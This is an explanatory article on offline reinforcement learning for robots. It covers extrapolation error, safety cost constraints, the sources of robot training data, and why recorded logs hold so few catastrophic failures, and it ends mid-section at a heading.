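# Safe and human-controlled data in offline reinforcement learning, and whether it must exclude catastrophic failures

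## What is offline reinforcement learning, and what counts as safe data?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a robot, or any other program that makes a series of decisions, from a fixed set of recorded experience. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error, acting, observing the result and adjusting. In the offline version, it learns only from actions recorded beforehand, usually those of a person or another program. This suits robotics, because a half-trained robot that experiments can break things or hurt people. But the people who make the recordings also try not to break things, so the recordings contain few or no crashes and give the robot little information about the crashes it has to avoid. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, partly because they mean quite different things by "failure" and "safe".

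A robot that carries meal trays along a hospital corridor is at each moment in some *state*, which consists of its position and speed and the positions of walls, doors and people. It takes an *action*, here a speed and a steering angle, and then receives a *reward*, a number that scores what happened. The designers might give one point per metre of progress and a hundred for arrival. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. A log of the robot's trips stores every step as a tuple (s, a, r, s′) of state, action, reward and next state. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call whatever produced the log the *behaviour policy*, whether that was a nurse with a joystick, a scripted controller or a mixture.

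Most of the methods estimate an *action value*, written Q(s, a): the total future reward to expect if the robot takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Later rewards usually count a little less, through a discount factor γ just below 1. Action values obey a recursion that makes them learnable from single steps:

Q(s, a) = r + γ Q(s′, a′), on average over what may happen next,

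where a′ is the action the policy would take in the next state.

An online learner drives the robot with its current policy, adds the new steps to its data, improves the policy and drives again. An offline learner receives the log once and doesn't control the robot until training is over. *Behaviour cloning* also uses only the log, but it ignores the rewards and treats each recorded action as the right answer for its state, much as an image classifier treats its labels. A tray robot trained this way will at best drive about as well as the people it copies. Offline reinforcement learning is meant to do better by using the rewards. If one operator was quick through the lobby and another was quick on the ward, it can learn a policy that is quick in both places.

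Even with perfect examples, a cloned policy's mistakes can compound. Levine and colleagues restate a known result that if a cloned policy errs with probability ε per step on the recorded states, the best general bound on its mistakes over H steps grows with εH². The bound grows this fast because one mistake can put the robot in a state that nobody recorded, where more mistakes are likely. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, that term is 10. It falls to 0.1 if an expert can label the states that the learned policy visits. But collecting those labels requires letting the learned policy control the robot, which a cautious developer wanted to avoid.

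### Why an untried action can look too good

Suppose the hospital staff never drove the tray robot faster than 0.8 metres per second, though its motors allow 2. The numbers below are invented, but the mechanism is general.

The learner takes one recorded step, in which the robot moved at 0.8 metres per second, earned a reward of 1 and reached state s′. To value that step, it needs the value of the best action available in s′, so it compares all the speeds the motors allow, including 2 metres per second. The log contains no trip at that speed, but the neural network that stores the action values still returns a number for it, which may well be high because faster trips earned more in the log. Suppose the number is 14, while the best recorded speed has a value of 10. Suppose also that the true value of 2 metres per second is −50, because the robot could not stop for a patient coming round the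 corner. The learner picks the maximum, 14, and sets the value of the recorded step to 1 + 0.99 × 14 = 14.86, when it should be 10.9. The value of an action in the log is now wrong, and the next update carries the error one step further back.

This happens even if the network's value estimates for unrecorded actions are too high as often as they are too low, because taking the maximum selects the ones that are too high. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the underlying problem *extrapolation error* and notes that a value estimate may be arbitrarily bad where there are no data nearby.

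An online learner also overrates some actions, but it lowers its estimate when it tries one and gets a poor result. For the tray robot, that poor result would be the collision. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) identifies the loss of this self-correction as the main problem with offline learning. It adds that the error can reinforce itself, because neural networks are smooth and raising the estimated value of one action tends to raise the estimates for similar actions that aren't in the data.

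*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measured this effect by comparing the size of recorded actions with the size of the actions that maximise the learned value. The recorded actions averaged roughly 60 to 80 percent of the largest possible size, while the value-maximising ones were almost always at the edge of the permitted range, outside anything in the data. More data of the same sort does not generally help. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment on a simulated running robot in which performance improved during offline training and then collapsed, even with larger datasets. The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which means giving low values to actions that the data hardly cover. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes computing the updates with actions whose value estimates are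 less uncertain.

Levine and colleagues also mention a limit that no algorithm removes. If the log never reaches the high-reward parts of the environment, the learner may have no way to discover them, and they assume that the log does reach them. Careful data collection leaves a similar gap in the harmful parts, since nobody visits those on purpose, so an assumption of good coverage is much harder to defend there.

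### Costs and constraints

Designers could express harm as a negative reward, but then a large enough bonus for punctuality would outweigh a bump. Most research on safety therefore records a separate *cost*, c, alongside the reward, typically 1 when the robot breaks a stated rule and 0 otherwise. The rule for the tray robot might be to keep 30 centimetres away from people. In their *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wachi, Shen and Sui go through seven ways of turning such costs into a constraint. The most popular one puts a ceiling on the average:

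maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ κ,

where R(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, C(π) is its expected total cost and κ is the limit. Offline versions usually add a requirement that the learned policy stay close to the behaviour policy, as *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) does.

Reward matters for safety too, because a robot that does nothing incurs no safety penalties. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language-action models on simulated household tasks. These models are large robot policies that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into motor commands. Models without training on those tasks looked safe in 78 to 83 percent of runs but completed the task in fewer than 2 percent. In between half and four-fifths of the apparently safe runs, the robot never touched a relevant object.

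An average limit suits harms that people can tolerate in small amounts. With κ at 0.1 per trip, the tray robot may pass too close to someone once in every ten trips, or ten times on one trip in a hundred. If the cost is 0 or 1, a brushed sleeve counts the same as a broken hip. Wachi and colleagues collect some stricter formulations, which bound the probability of ever entering an unsafe state or require the constraint to hold with probability 1. An average limit also bounds the probability of at least one violation, because that probability can never exceed the expected number of violations. A limit of 0.001 per trip therefore guarantees that at most one trip in a thousand contains any.

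The strictest common version sets the limit to zero. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states it as maximising R(π) subject to C(π) = 0. Costs cannot be negative, so an average cost of zero means that the policy has zero probability of a violation. This is the natural formulation when a single violation is unacceptable. However, the constraint applies to the trained policy's behaviour when deployed, so a log containing only zero costs does not show that a new policy meets it.

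### Failures, violations and catastrophes

If the tray robot goes to the wrong ward, it has failed at its task but harmed nobody. If it arrives on time after passing 10 centimetres from a visitor, it has succeeded at its task but violated a constraint. If it knocks a patient down the stairs, the violation is a catastrophe. People call all three "failures", and they often use evidence about task failures to support claims about catastrophes.

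A policy can complete its task and still behave unsafely. Between 6 and 21 percent of the successful runs of the policies that Peng and colleagues trained broke a safety rule on the way to the goal. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to put a coffee can on a plate while a bottle rests on the can. The robot pulls the can away, the bottle falls, and a conventional checker records a success. Task failures and safety violations are still correlated. *SafeManip* (2026) reports that, each time a safety-relevant situation arose, failed runs were about 1.7 to 7 times as likely as successful ones to end in a violation, though the violation rate for successful runs was never zero. Data on task failures therefore carry some information about safety, but they are a poor substitute for data on violations.

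Most violations are not catastrophes. One rule in *ManiGuard*, for example, forbids the robot to spill more than 15 percent of a liquid. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use "catastrophe" only for errors that cannot be repaired. Their example is a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later. They argue that nearly all of learning theory assumes a learner can recover from any mistake and may therefore try everything. The essay *learning with catastrophes* defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. The two definitions differ in some cases, since some irreparable losses are small, but under either one nobody can learn about catastrophes by collecting a few hundred of them.

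For this reason, experiments mostly use stand-ins for real catastrophes. *Trial without Error* (2017), an early study of human oversight during training, used Atari video games and stated that no action in those games is catastrophic. It instead labelled certain outcomes catastrophic, such as letting the paddle in Pong drift near the bottom of the screen. In *FailPoint-X* (2026), by Li, Yan and colleagues, a failure is a simulated run that has not finished after one and a half times the average length of a human demonstration. These failures include missed grasps, wrong placements, drawers left open and some collisions. Both designs are reasonable for what they test, but neither can establish how a surgical robot or a car should learn about disasters.

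### How data come to be safe

A log may contain no accidents because the operators drove carefully, as the hospital staff did when they kept the tray robot slow and well clear of people. Such a log contains detailed examples of good driving but almost nothing about what happens as the robot approaches danger.

A log may also be safe because someone has filtered it. Peng and colleagues delete every demonstration that fails the task or breaks a rule before training on the rest. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) studies this kind of filtering on standard simulated tasks. On one of them, a running robot with a speed limit, cloning the whole dataset gave a policy with a cost of 106 against a budget of 20. Cloning only the runs within budget reduced the cost to 3, and the reward fell from 2,596 to 2,170. A run counts as safe here if its total cost stays within 20 or 25, depending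 on the task, so a "safe" run may well contain violations. Haroon and Fleming's own method is for datasets in which not every run has been labelled. It certifies a selection of runs, with at most a 10 percent chance of certifying one in which more than a quarter of the runs are over budget. They state that the certificate covers the training set, not the policy. The stricter term *safe-only data* applies only to logs with no recorded violation.

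Finally, a log may contain no failures because someone intervened to prevent them. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes robot recordings in which an outside intervention stops the robot whenever it nears an obstacle. The last recorded state breaks no rule, but without the intervention the robot's momentum would have carried it into a collision moments later. The log therefore includes the approach to danger but not the collision. If it records the stop as an ordinary end of the trip with a cost of zero, a learning algorithm will assign no further cost to a state half a second before a crash. Interventions also have to come early enough. In *Trial without Error*, the overseer could keep the Pong paddle out of the forbidden zone by intervening at the last moment, but often could not prevent the loss of a point,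 because the decisive error had occurred hundreds of frames earlier.

These histories matter because they can produce identical logs, with a cost column full of zeros, even though they involved different amounts of harm. Careful driving and timely intervention prevented harm, while filtering removed the record of harm that had already occurred, at least where the runs took place in the real world.

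### Causing failures and keeping them

The question of whether prior data must exclude catastrophic failures therefore has two parts. The first is whether anyone may cause failures, or knowingly allow them, to obtain data. The second is whether engineers should train on failures already in a log.

One can consistently oppose causing catastrophic failures to collect data and still support training on recordings of them. If the tray robot once injured a patient by accident, nobody may stage a repeat, but deleting the recording would not help the patient and may destroy the only evidence of how the injury happened. In simulation, even collecting new crashes injures nobody. Peng and colleagues use a simulator because, they argue, physical damage is too costly and too hard to reverse for robots to learn safety mainly from real failures. Their decision to discard failed and unsafe demonstrations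 is a separate choice about training. The danger of real crashes does not justify it, because the automated demonstrations they filter are also simulated. Li and colleagues test the training question directly, though only for task failures. They compare a policy that clones only human recoveries from failed runs with one that also learns from the failed runs.

The effect of keeping a failure in the dataset also depends on the algorithm. Behaviour cloning learns to imitate all the actions in its training data, including those that led to a crash. A method that uses rewards or costs can learn from the same recording to avoid those actions.

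## Where does prior robot data come from?

The failures in a log depend largely on who was controlling the robot and how careful they had to be. Prior robot data comes from controllers that engineers write by hand, from controllers and learned policies that companies already use, from people steering robots remotely, and sometimes from researchers letting robots move at random. Many datasets mix these sources, which differ in cost, in who prevents accidents, and in how many of the robot's possible states and actions they cover.

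### Hand-designed controllers

A hand-designed, or scripted, controller divides a task into stages, such as finding an object, approaching it, gripping it and carrying it away. In the usual design, described in the robot data survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), planning software turns each stage into collision-free joint movements for the arm, and a camera or sensor reading starts the next stage. The engineers therefore prevent most accidents before the robot moves. They also do most of their work in advance, so the robot can then repeat the task many times with little attention. However, the recordings show much the same behaviour each time and rarely cover situations that the engineers did not foresee.

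Scripted robots still fail at their tasks. Early grasping projects ran scripts repeatedly and recorded both successful and failed grasps. One 2015 project, covered in the survey by Ye and colleagues, collected 50,000 grasp attempts in 700 hours. A missed grasp does little damage, so researchers had little reason to prevent it.

Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022) make the fullest case for scripted data in *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, which presents their Real-ORL project. They objected that the data in simulated benchmarks often come from policies that are exploring or half-trained. Offline learning is supposed to avoid running such policies on a physical robot. Zhou and colleagues expected real data to come from well-behaved policies that respect safety and budget limits, even if those policies don't always succeed.

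They used a common research arm, fixed to a table and fitted with a two-finger gripper. It had four tasks, which were to reach a position, slide a heavy glass lid to a goal, lift the lid by 10 centimetres, and pick up the lid and place it on a chopping board. Under expert supervision, they wrote a script for each task that moved the gripper in tiny steps from one sub-goal to the next. The resulting dataset has 2,956 trajectories, each a recording of one attempt. The scripts' average scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.96 across the four tasks, close to those of a person steering the same arm (0.83 to 1.0). Including the test runs, they recorded more than 6,500 trajectories over 800 robot hours and 270 hours of human labour, or about two and a half minutes of human work per trajectory.

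### Why Real-ORL left out bad data

Designers of earlier benchmarks had often made their data worse on purpose, for example by adding noise to an expert's actions, so that algorithms had something to improve on. Zhou and colleagues gave three reasons for not doing this:

- A real robot that collects random or exploratory data on its own needs comprehensive safety constraints and expert oversight.
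- If experts have to be there anyway, it makes more sense for them to record meaningful attempts at a real task.
- It is more practical to design a good strategy for each task and test the algorithms against strong data than to work with compromised data.

The first two reasons concern the risk and cost of collecting bad data, and the third concerns how to run a fair experiment. None of them justifies deleting failures already in a log.

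### What the algorithms learned from scripted data

The experiments compared behaviour cloning with three offline reinforcement learning methods. AWAC (advantage-weighted actor-critic) estimates action values and favours the better recorded actions, while keeping the policy close to the data. IQL (implicit Q-learning) also estimates action values, but avoids estimating them for actions that aren't in the log. MOReL learns a model of how the robot and the lid move, then trains a policy inside that model.

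When trained only on recordings of the task being tested, all four methods did about equally well at reaching. IQL beat cloning at sliding (0.77 against 0.68) and lifting (0.88 against 0.82). Cloning did best at pick-and-place, the hardest task, scoring 0.82 against 0.75 for the next-best method. So using rewards sometimes helps even when the recordings are already good. Each score comes from only 12 test runs, or 36 for the policies that mattered most to the conclusions.

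Safe data did not guarantee safe policies. Zhou and colleagues tried each method with four combinations of input and output format on each task, which makes 48 configurations for the three offline reinforcement learning methods. Six of these crashed violently in testing, while none of the 16 cloning configurations did. All six used policies that output an absolute target position for each joint rather than a change from the current position. This is plausibly because a bad absolute target can send the arm across the table, whereas a bad change moves it only a little. If so, the choice of output format prevented crashes that neither the data nor the algorithm would have prevented.

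Real-ORL also tested the effect of missing data. Zhou and colleagues deleted every sliding trajectory that started with the lid in the central third of the workspace, then tested the policies there.

| Method | Centre score, centre data deleted | Centre score, all data |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| MOReL | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| AWAC | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| IQL | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Cloning got slightly worse without the central data, and the other three did not. The missing region lay between two recorded ones, and sliding a lid from the centre is much like sliding it from the left or right, so the result is encouraging for gaps of that kind. I wouldn't expect it to carry over to a log without crashes, which lacks the states beyond the edge of normal operation, where the right action may be quite unlike anything recorded.

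Instead of using random data, the project reused recordings from other tasks. The new task's reward function can score the old recordings, so no new data is needed. MOReL's lifting score rose from 0.68 to 0.90 when it also trained on data from sliding and pick-and-place. IQL did better at pick-and-place after training only on sliding and lifting (0.84) than after training on pick-and-place itself (0.60), apparently because it learned to grasp the lid better. However, its lifting score fell from 0.88 to 0.68 when it trained on all three tasks together. Data from other tasks can therefore help a lot, but it is hard to predict when. These recordings also widen coverage only within safe behaviour, because every script used to collect them was careful.

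### Earlier controllers and learned policies

Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) point out in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* that robots already in service generally have logs from human operators or simpler controllers, and that learning from these logs takes up no robot time. The logs may cover only a narrow range of behavior, though, because operators who depend on a machine don't let it try unusual actions. A policy that learns on the live machine must also explore cautiously because its actions have consequences, so its data cover very little of the possible states and actions.

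In a simulator nobody has to be cautious. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, built a widely used set of simulated benchmarks for offline learning. They chose simulation mainly because it lets researchers test a new policy accurately, which on a real system would mean collecting more data. The best-known D4RL tasks involve simulated running robots, which should go as fast as possible without falling over. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes five datasets for each robot:

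- "Random" data come from a policy with no training at all.
- "Medium" data come from a policy with about a third of an expert's performance.
- "Expert" data come from a fully trained policy.
- "Medium-expert" data are half medium and half expert.
- "Medium-replay" data contain everything the learner experienced on its way to the medium level, including its early blunders.

The replay data contain many falls. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) gives figures that allow a rough count for the hopper, a one-legged robot. The hopper's medium-replay dataset has 2,041 attempts and 402,000 steps, an average of 197 steps per attempt. An attempt that reaches the time limit takes 1,000 steps, so at most 402 attempts can have lasted that long. At least 1,639, or four in five, ended early, normally because the robot fell. Expert attempts averaged 973 steps. *Offline Policy Optimization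 with Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes replay data as high in coverage and uneven in quality. An algorithm that does well on replay data has been trained on many failures, which a log from a real hospital robot would not contain.

D4RL does include data that look more like real logs. They come from a planner steering a ball through mazes, hand-written controllers driving a simulated car, and people demonstrating tasks with a simulated robot hand, though only 25 times per task. One traffic-control dataset is labelled "human" but comes from a mathematical model of drivers. Fu and colleagues found that the algorithms of the time did best on data from trained policies, and struggled with small sets of demonstrations and with recordings of behaviour that had no particular goal. They concluded that the earlier focus on data from trained policies could give a misleading sense of progress.

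Learned policies can also collect data on real hardware if failures do little damage. Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, used the TriFinger, a robot with three short arms that pushes or lifts a cube. They trained policies by trial and error in simulation, varying friction and other physical properties between attempts so that the policies would work on real robots. They also penalised jerky commands, which wear out the motors. They then tested 20 trained policies on the real robots and used the best one to collect the data.

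Six robots collected the data with nobody watching. Each robot sat in a closed housing, and a high barrier kept the cube within reach. The robots checked their cameras and joints at regular intervals, and if a check failed, the system shut that robot down and emailed the maintainers. Each full dataset took 16 hours to collect for pushing (3,840 attempts) or 20 hours for lifting (2,400 attempts).

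The expert policy succeeded in 92 percent of its pushing attempts but only 66 percent of its lifting attempts. Gürtler and colleagues also made datasets in which half the attempts came from a weaker policy with random noise added to its actions. In these, the success rates fell to 51 percent for pushing and 40 percent for lifting. They could record thousands of real failures because the enclosure prevented harm even when the policy failed, and the worst likely outcome was a dropped cube. The same approach would not work for a robot that shares a corridor with patients.

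Laboratories produce similar failures whenever they test their policies, but they seldom publish these failures. *Rollout then Recycle* (Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen, 2026) released 3,118 test runs of seven policies on 12 tabletop tasks. The policies failed in 73 percent of the runs and in all 270 attempts to clip a cable into place. One operator looked after three robot stations, reset the objects by hand and decided when to stop each run.

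A successful run in this dataset ends when the task is completed, but a failed run ends when the operator gives up. The end marker of a failed run therefore reflects a human decision, and the robot may have been in an ordinary state at the time. A learning algorithm that treats the marker as a true ending will misjudge that state, as it would with an automatic stop in front of an obstacle. Selvaraj and colleagues also warn that a recording's length reveals whether the run failed, so a model can learn to recognise failures from length alone, regardless of what went wrong.

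### Human teleoperation

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot throughout the task. Some operators move a small copy of the arm, and the real arm follows. Others use joysticks, virtual-reality controllers or smartphones, or take hold of the arm and guide it directly. People can handle tasks that no automatic controller does well yet, and they adapt when an object slips or rolls away. Every minute of data requires an operator's time, as well as the robot and someone to reset the scene.

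*Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues, 2019) described a trade-off between robots that collect data by themselves, which produce many noisy recordings, and people, who produce fewer but better ones. Companies have since narrowed the gap by spending more. RoboTurk gathered about 111 hours of data, while *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) presents more than a million trajectories covering 217 tasks, with people checking the recordings for quality.

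The operator is also the main safeguard, and careful steering means that few dangerous situations appear in the log. Demonstrations tend to start from a tidy position. They leave out most of the awkward states a robot's own mistakes would put it in, along with the actions needed to recover. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) tries to fill this gap in simulation. Four operators took over in 413 scenes where something had already gone wrong, and recorded 3,184 recoveries.

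People make mistakes too, but dataset builders usually keep only the attempts that worked. If a nurse steering the tray robot clips a door frame and starts again, the first attempt probably never reaches the dataset. The 600 human demonstrations that Selvaraj and colleagues released alongside their test runs are all successes by design. The main table in the survey by Ye and colleagues covers 44 real-robot datasets. It mentions failure labels for two of them and a record of whether each grasp succeeded for two more. The true number is somewhat higher, because at least one other dataset in the table also labels errors, but the survey still lists failures and recoveries among the scarcest kinds of robot data.

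Discarding failed attempts can remove a sizeable share of the data. Li and colleagues logged all 2,823 attempts by an operator practising recoveries from a simulated robot's failures. About 11 percent of the attempts failed, even with a person in control. They compared their collection with seven others and found none that states whether it kept failed attempts. Keeping them did not take much time. Marking the failures took 5.4 hours and controlling the robot took 14, though these figures exclude other collection time.

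Operators can also produce failures in large numbers. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) presents 5,202 real trajectories, of which 4,545 failed. A learned policy produced only 207 of the trajectories, so people must have controlled the robot in at least 4,338 of the failures. Competent operators don't fail that often by accident, so they presumably failed on purpose, in ways they knew the robot would survive.

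### Random collection

Random collection is the easiest method to program because nobody has to define a goal or write a script. The computer picks actions at random and records the results, so the data include actions that no sensible controller would choose. D4RL contains random data for its running robots and for a traffic simulation, where vehicles accelerate and brake at random to produce more varied behaviour than the modelled drivers do.

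Wide coverage of actions doesn't guarantee wide coverage of states. An arm that moves at random will almost never pick up a glass lid, and would probably drop it if it did, so it records almost nothing about carrying one. This is a reason to doubt that random data would be a good source of information about catastrophes, even if the damage could be ignored. Many of the accidents that matter happen to robots that are competent enough to get into a dangerous position, such as halfway down a corridor with a full tray.

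Zhou and colleagues reject random behaviour on real hardware because it is unsafe and bad for the machine. Preventing damage requires a cage, limits on force and speed, or constant supervision, so random data are no longer easy to collect. A workable compromise, used for the TriFinger datasets, is to add random noise to a partly trained policy and run the robot inside an enclosure. Researchers have also crashed small drones on purpose, but such projects are rare.

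Where random data do exist, they can be useful for tasks that nobody had in mind when collecting them. Kumar and Singh (2021) describe a method called COG that combines recordings of one task with a larger pool of random or scripted behaviour. In their example, a robot has learned to take an object out of an open drawer, but the drawer is now closed. The pool includes recordings of drawers opening. COG gives every step in the pool a reward of zero, then spreads action values backwards from the successful grasp to the open drawer, and from there to the closed one. On a real robot, the learned policy succeeded in 7 of 8 trials, although no recording showed the whole sequence. The best method based on cloning failed in all its trials.

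The zero reward is harmless when the pool contains only pointless movements. If the pool contained a collision, the same rule would score it no worse than a pointless movement. Anyone who wants to learn about danger from such a pool first has to assign penalties to the harmful events.

### Collections that keep failures and takeovers

Since about 2025, several groups have published data that earlier projects threw away. The largest recent example is AgiBot World 2026, which the Shanghai robot maker AGIBOT has released in stages. For the June release, operators deliberately explored how objects and materials respond to the robot (AGIBOT, 2026). The recordings include missed grasps, collisions, dropped objects and splashed liquids. This method provides some of the variety of random collection, while a person decides how roughly the robot handles things.

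The September release is intended for reinforcement learning. According to AGIBOT, it contains 11,430 real trajectories from 14 household and industrial tasks, such as plugging in network cables and unlocking doors. Learned policies produced 1,024 successful and 1,369 failed attempts, so they failed 57 percent of the time. The other trajectories are human demonstrations and runs in which a person took over from the policy. Annotators marked 5,795 stretches in which the robot was in an error state and 10,684 in which a person intervened.

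A takeover recording shows what the policy was doing beforehand, when the person stepped in and how they fixed the problem. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, also describes fields for the cause of an error and whether the situation was restorable. These labels are useful for safety because they let an algorithm tell a human rescue from an ordinary ending, and let an engineer separate mistakes the robot could undo from those it could not. As with any intervention, though, the log doesn't include the harm the person prevented.

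People reintroduce selection when they reuse such data. The dataset behind *Robometer* (2026), a model that scores robot attempts, draws on a collection of autonomous runs, but it includes a failed run from that collection only if a successful run had the same instruction. This rule makes sense for comparing good and bad attempts, but it excludes every task at which the robot always failed.

Smaller laboratories may soon add more failure data. The RobIn Lab at the University of Texas has opened Oopsie Data, a crowdsourced collection of manipulation failures, and Selvaraj and colleagues have submitted their test runs to it. Nearly all the failures in these collections are task failures, with some minor collisions and spills. People recorded these failures because they caused little damage, so the collections contain little about catastrophes.

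The table compares the four sources as they usually work on real robots. A simulator removes the physical risk from all of them.

| Source | How people gather it | Who or what prevents harm | Main cost | Coverage of states and actions | Failures it usually holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed controllers | Engineers write a script and the robot repeats it | The engineers, in advance | Design and expert supervision | Narrow; wider if the data combine several tasks | Missed grasps and imprecise placements |
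| Earlier controllers and learned policies | The robot logs its normal work or its test runs | Built-in limits, an enclosure or a supervisor | Low for existing logs; robot time and resets for new runs | Narrow for a settled controller; wider for a mix of policies | Few for a settled controller; many task failures for a weak policy |
| Human teleoperation | A person steers every attempt | The operator | Operator time for every minute of data | Rich around successful behaviour, thin around mistakes and recoveries | Few after selection, unless the project keeps or stages them |
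| Random collection | A computer picks actions by chance | A cage, force limits or constant supervision | Safety measures, wear and repairs | Wide in actions, shallow in states that require skill | Many aimless attempts, and collisions where the safeguards allow them |

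## Why do the data hold so few catastrophes?

An engineer who searches a robot's log for catastrophes will usually find none. Catastrophes are rare to begin with, and operators step in before many of them happen. People also delete failed runs or never store them, and a severe crash can destroy the recording along with the robot. These causes multiply, so the expected number of catastrophes in a dataset is

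N × p × (1 − i) × s × k,

where N is the number of trips or miles, p is the rate of catastrophes if nobody intervenes, i is the share that interventions prevent, s is the share of the remaining crashes whose recording survives, and k is the share of those recordings that people keep.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's tray robots make 100,000 trips and would seriously injure someone once in 5,000 trips if unsupervised. They would cause 20 injuries, but staff with a stop button prevent 19 of them. If four in five crash recordings survive and the engineers keep half of those, the dataset will contain 0.4 injuries on average, with about a two in three chance of containing none. Someone who concluded from a dataset with no injuries that the robots could safely run unsupervised would be badly wrong, because without staff they would injure 20 people over the same number of trips.

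Engineers can save more of the recordings without hurting anyone, whereas fewer interventions would mean more injuries.

### Takeovers, missing reports and broken recorders

Self-driving cars show how often people step in. A preprint of *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) gives a rate of about 2 disengagements per 100,000 miles, based on California's reports for 2021. A disengagement happens when the automated system switches off or the test driver takes over. We can't tell from this rate how many of these takeovers prevented a crash. If one in ten did, a million miles of test logs would lack two crashes that the software would have had on its own.

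Robot laboratories often discard failed demonstrations. Many road crashes never enter a database. According to the robotaxi company Waymo, the US road safety agency (NHTSA) estimates that 32 percent of crashes with injuries are never reported to police.

A severe crash may also cut the power before the computer has saved the last few seconds, which engineers need most. Airliners carry armoured recorders for this reason, but small drones usually don't. Even if the recording survives, the wrecked robot produces no more data, while the intact ones keep adding to the log. If one of ten drones breaks up on its first flight and the other nine make 100 flights each without crashing, the dataset contains one crash in 901 flights, although a tenth of the drones crashed.

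### The arithmetic of rare events

Fatal crashes are rare enough that most driving datasets would contain none by chance alone. If an event happens with probability p per mile, N miles will contain Np events on average. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^N, which is approximately exp(−Np) when p is small.

NHTSA estimated that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles (*Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*). Its early estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02 (Fox 32 Chicago, *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026*). That is roughly one death per 100 million miles, a distance that would take a car about 380 years to drive nonstop at 30 miles an hour.

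| Miles in the dataset | Expected events at one per 100 million miles | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 million | 1 | 37% |
| 300 million | 3 | 5% |
| 1 billion | 10 | 0.005% |

The calculation treats every mile as equally risky and every event as independent, and neither is quite true. The official rate counts deaths, so a crash that kills three people counts three times. The rate also averages over drunk drivers, speeding drivers and everyone else. A trained driver collecting data is probably safer than that average, so a million miles of such driving would probably contain fewer than 0.01 fatal events.

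One example would not teach a learner much anyway. Collecting a hundred fatal events at this rate would take 10 billion miles, and they would be of many different kinds. A kind that made up 1 percent of them would occur only once, on average, in those 10 billion miles.

### What driving datasets contain

Public datasets for training driving software are far smaller. nuScenes, one of the best known, contains 1,000 urban scenes of 20 seconds each. That is about five and a half hours of driving, or roughly 170 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates are in an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, so nuScenes would be unlikely to contain one even if its drivers had been careless.

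The drivers who produced the data were careful. *The Case for Negative Data* (Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) states that driving data typically come from expert drivers in cars fitted with sensors, and that most regular driving logs, including nuScenes, nuPlan and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, contain only safe driving.

Some newer datasets, such as Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025), select for unusual situations. In a test on 6.39 million miles of logs, its automated search picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1 percent. Human reviewers kept about 30 percent of these, or 0.03 percent of the original mileage. The largest groups involve intersections, debris on the road and pedestrians. These situations are hard to drive through, but most are presumably not crashes, so selecting rare scenes does not replace recording accidents.

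Studies of ordinary drivers contain many more crashes. In the largest, the US study SHRP 2, more than 3,500 people drove cars that recorded every trip. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) lists about 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes in 34.5 million miles. An algorithm flagged possible events, and people checked the video. The drivers were not experts, and nobody removed their crashes from the data.

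Still, SHRP 2's 2,000 crashes in 34.5 million miles amount to one per 17,000 miles, which is far more often than drivers injure anyone. The count is high because it includes very minor events. The lowest of the study's four severity levels is a low-risk tyre strike, according to *Multitasking additional-to-driving* (2020). Even a study of this size is too small to capture fatal crashes reliably. At the 2025 death rate, one would expect about 0.4 deaths in the whole study, with a 68 percent chance of none.

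Records of severe crashes exist elsewhere, but few contain the sequences of states and actions that offline reinforcement learning needs. Police and government reports describe crashes in words, and dashcam or surveillance videos show them from one angle. *RCG* (2025) reports that the video datasets are typically small, with coarse labels such as the time of the crash, and that only a few include even a small number of the vehicles' paths. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes similar limitations in crash data generally, and therefore uses the few reconstructed crashes as patterns for simulated ones.

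### The curse of rarity

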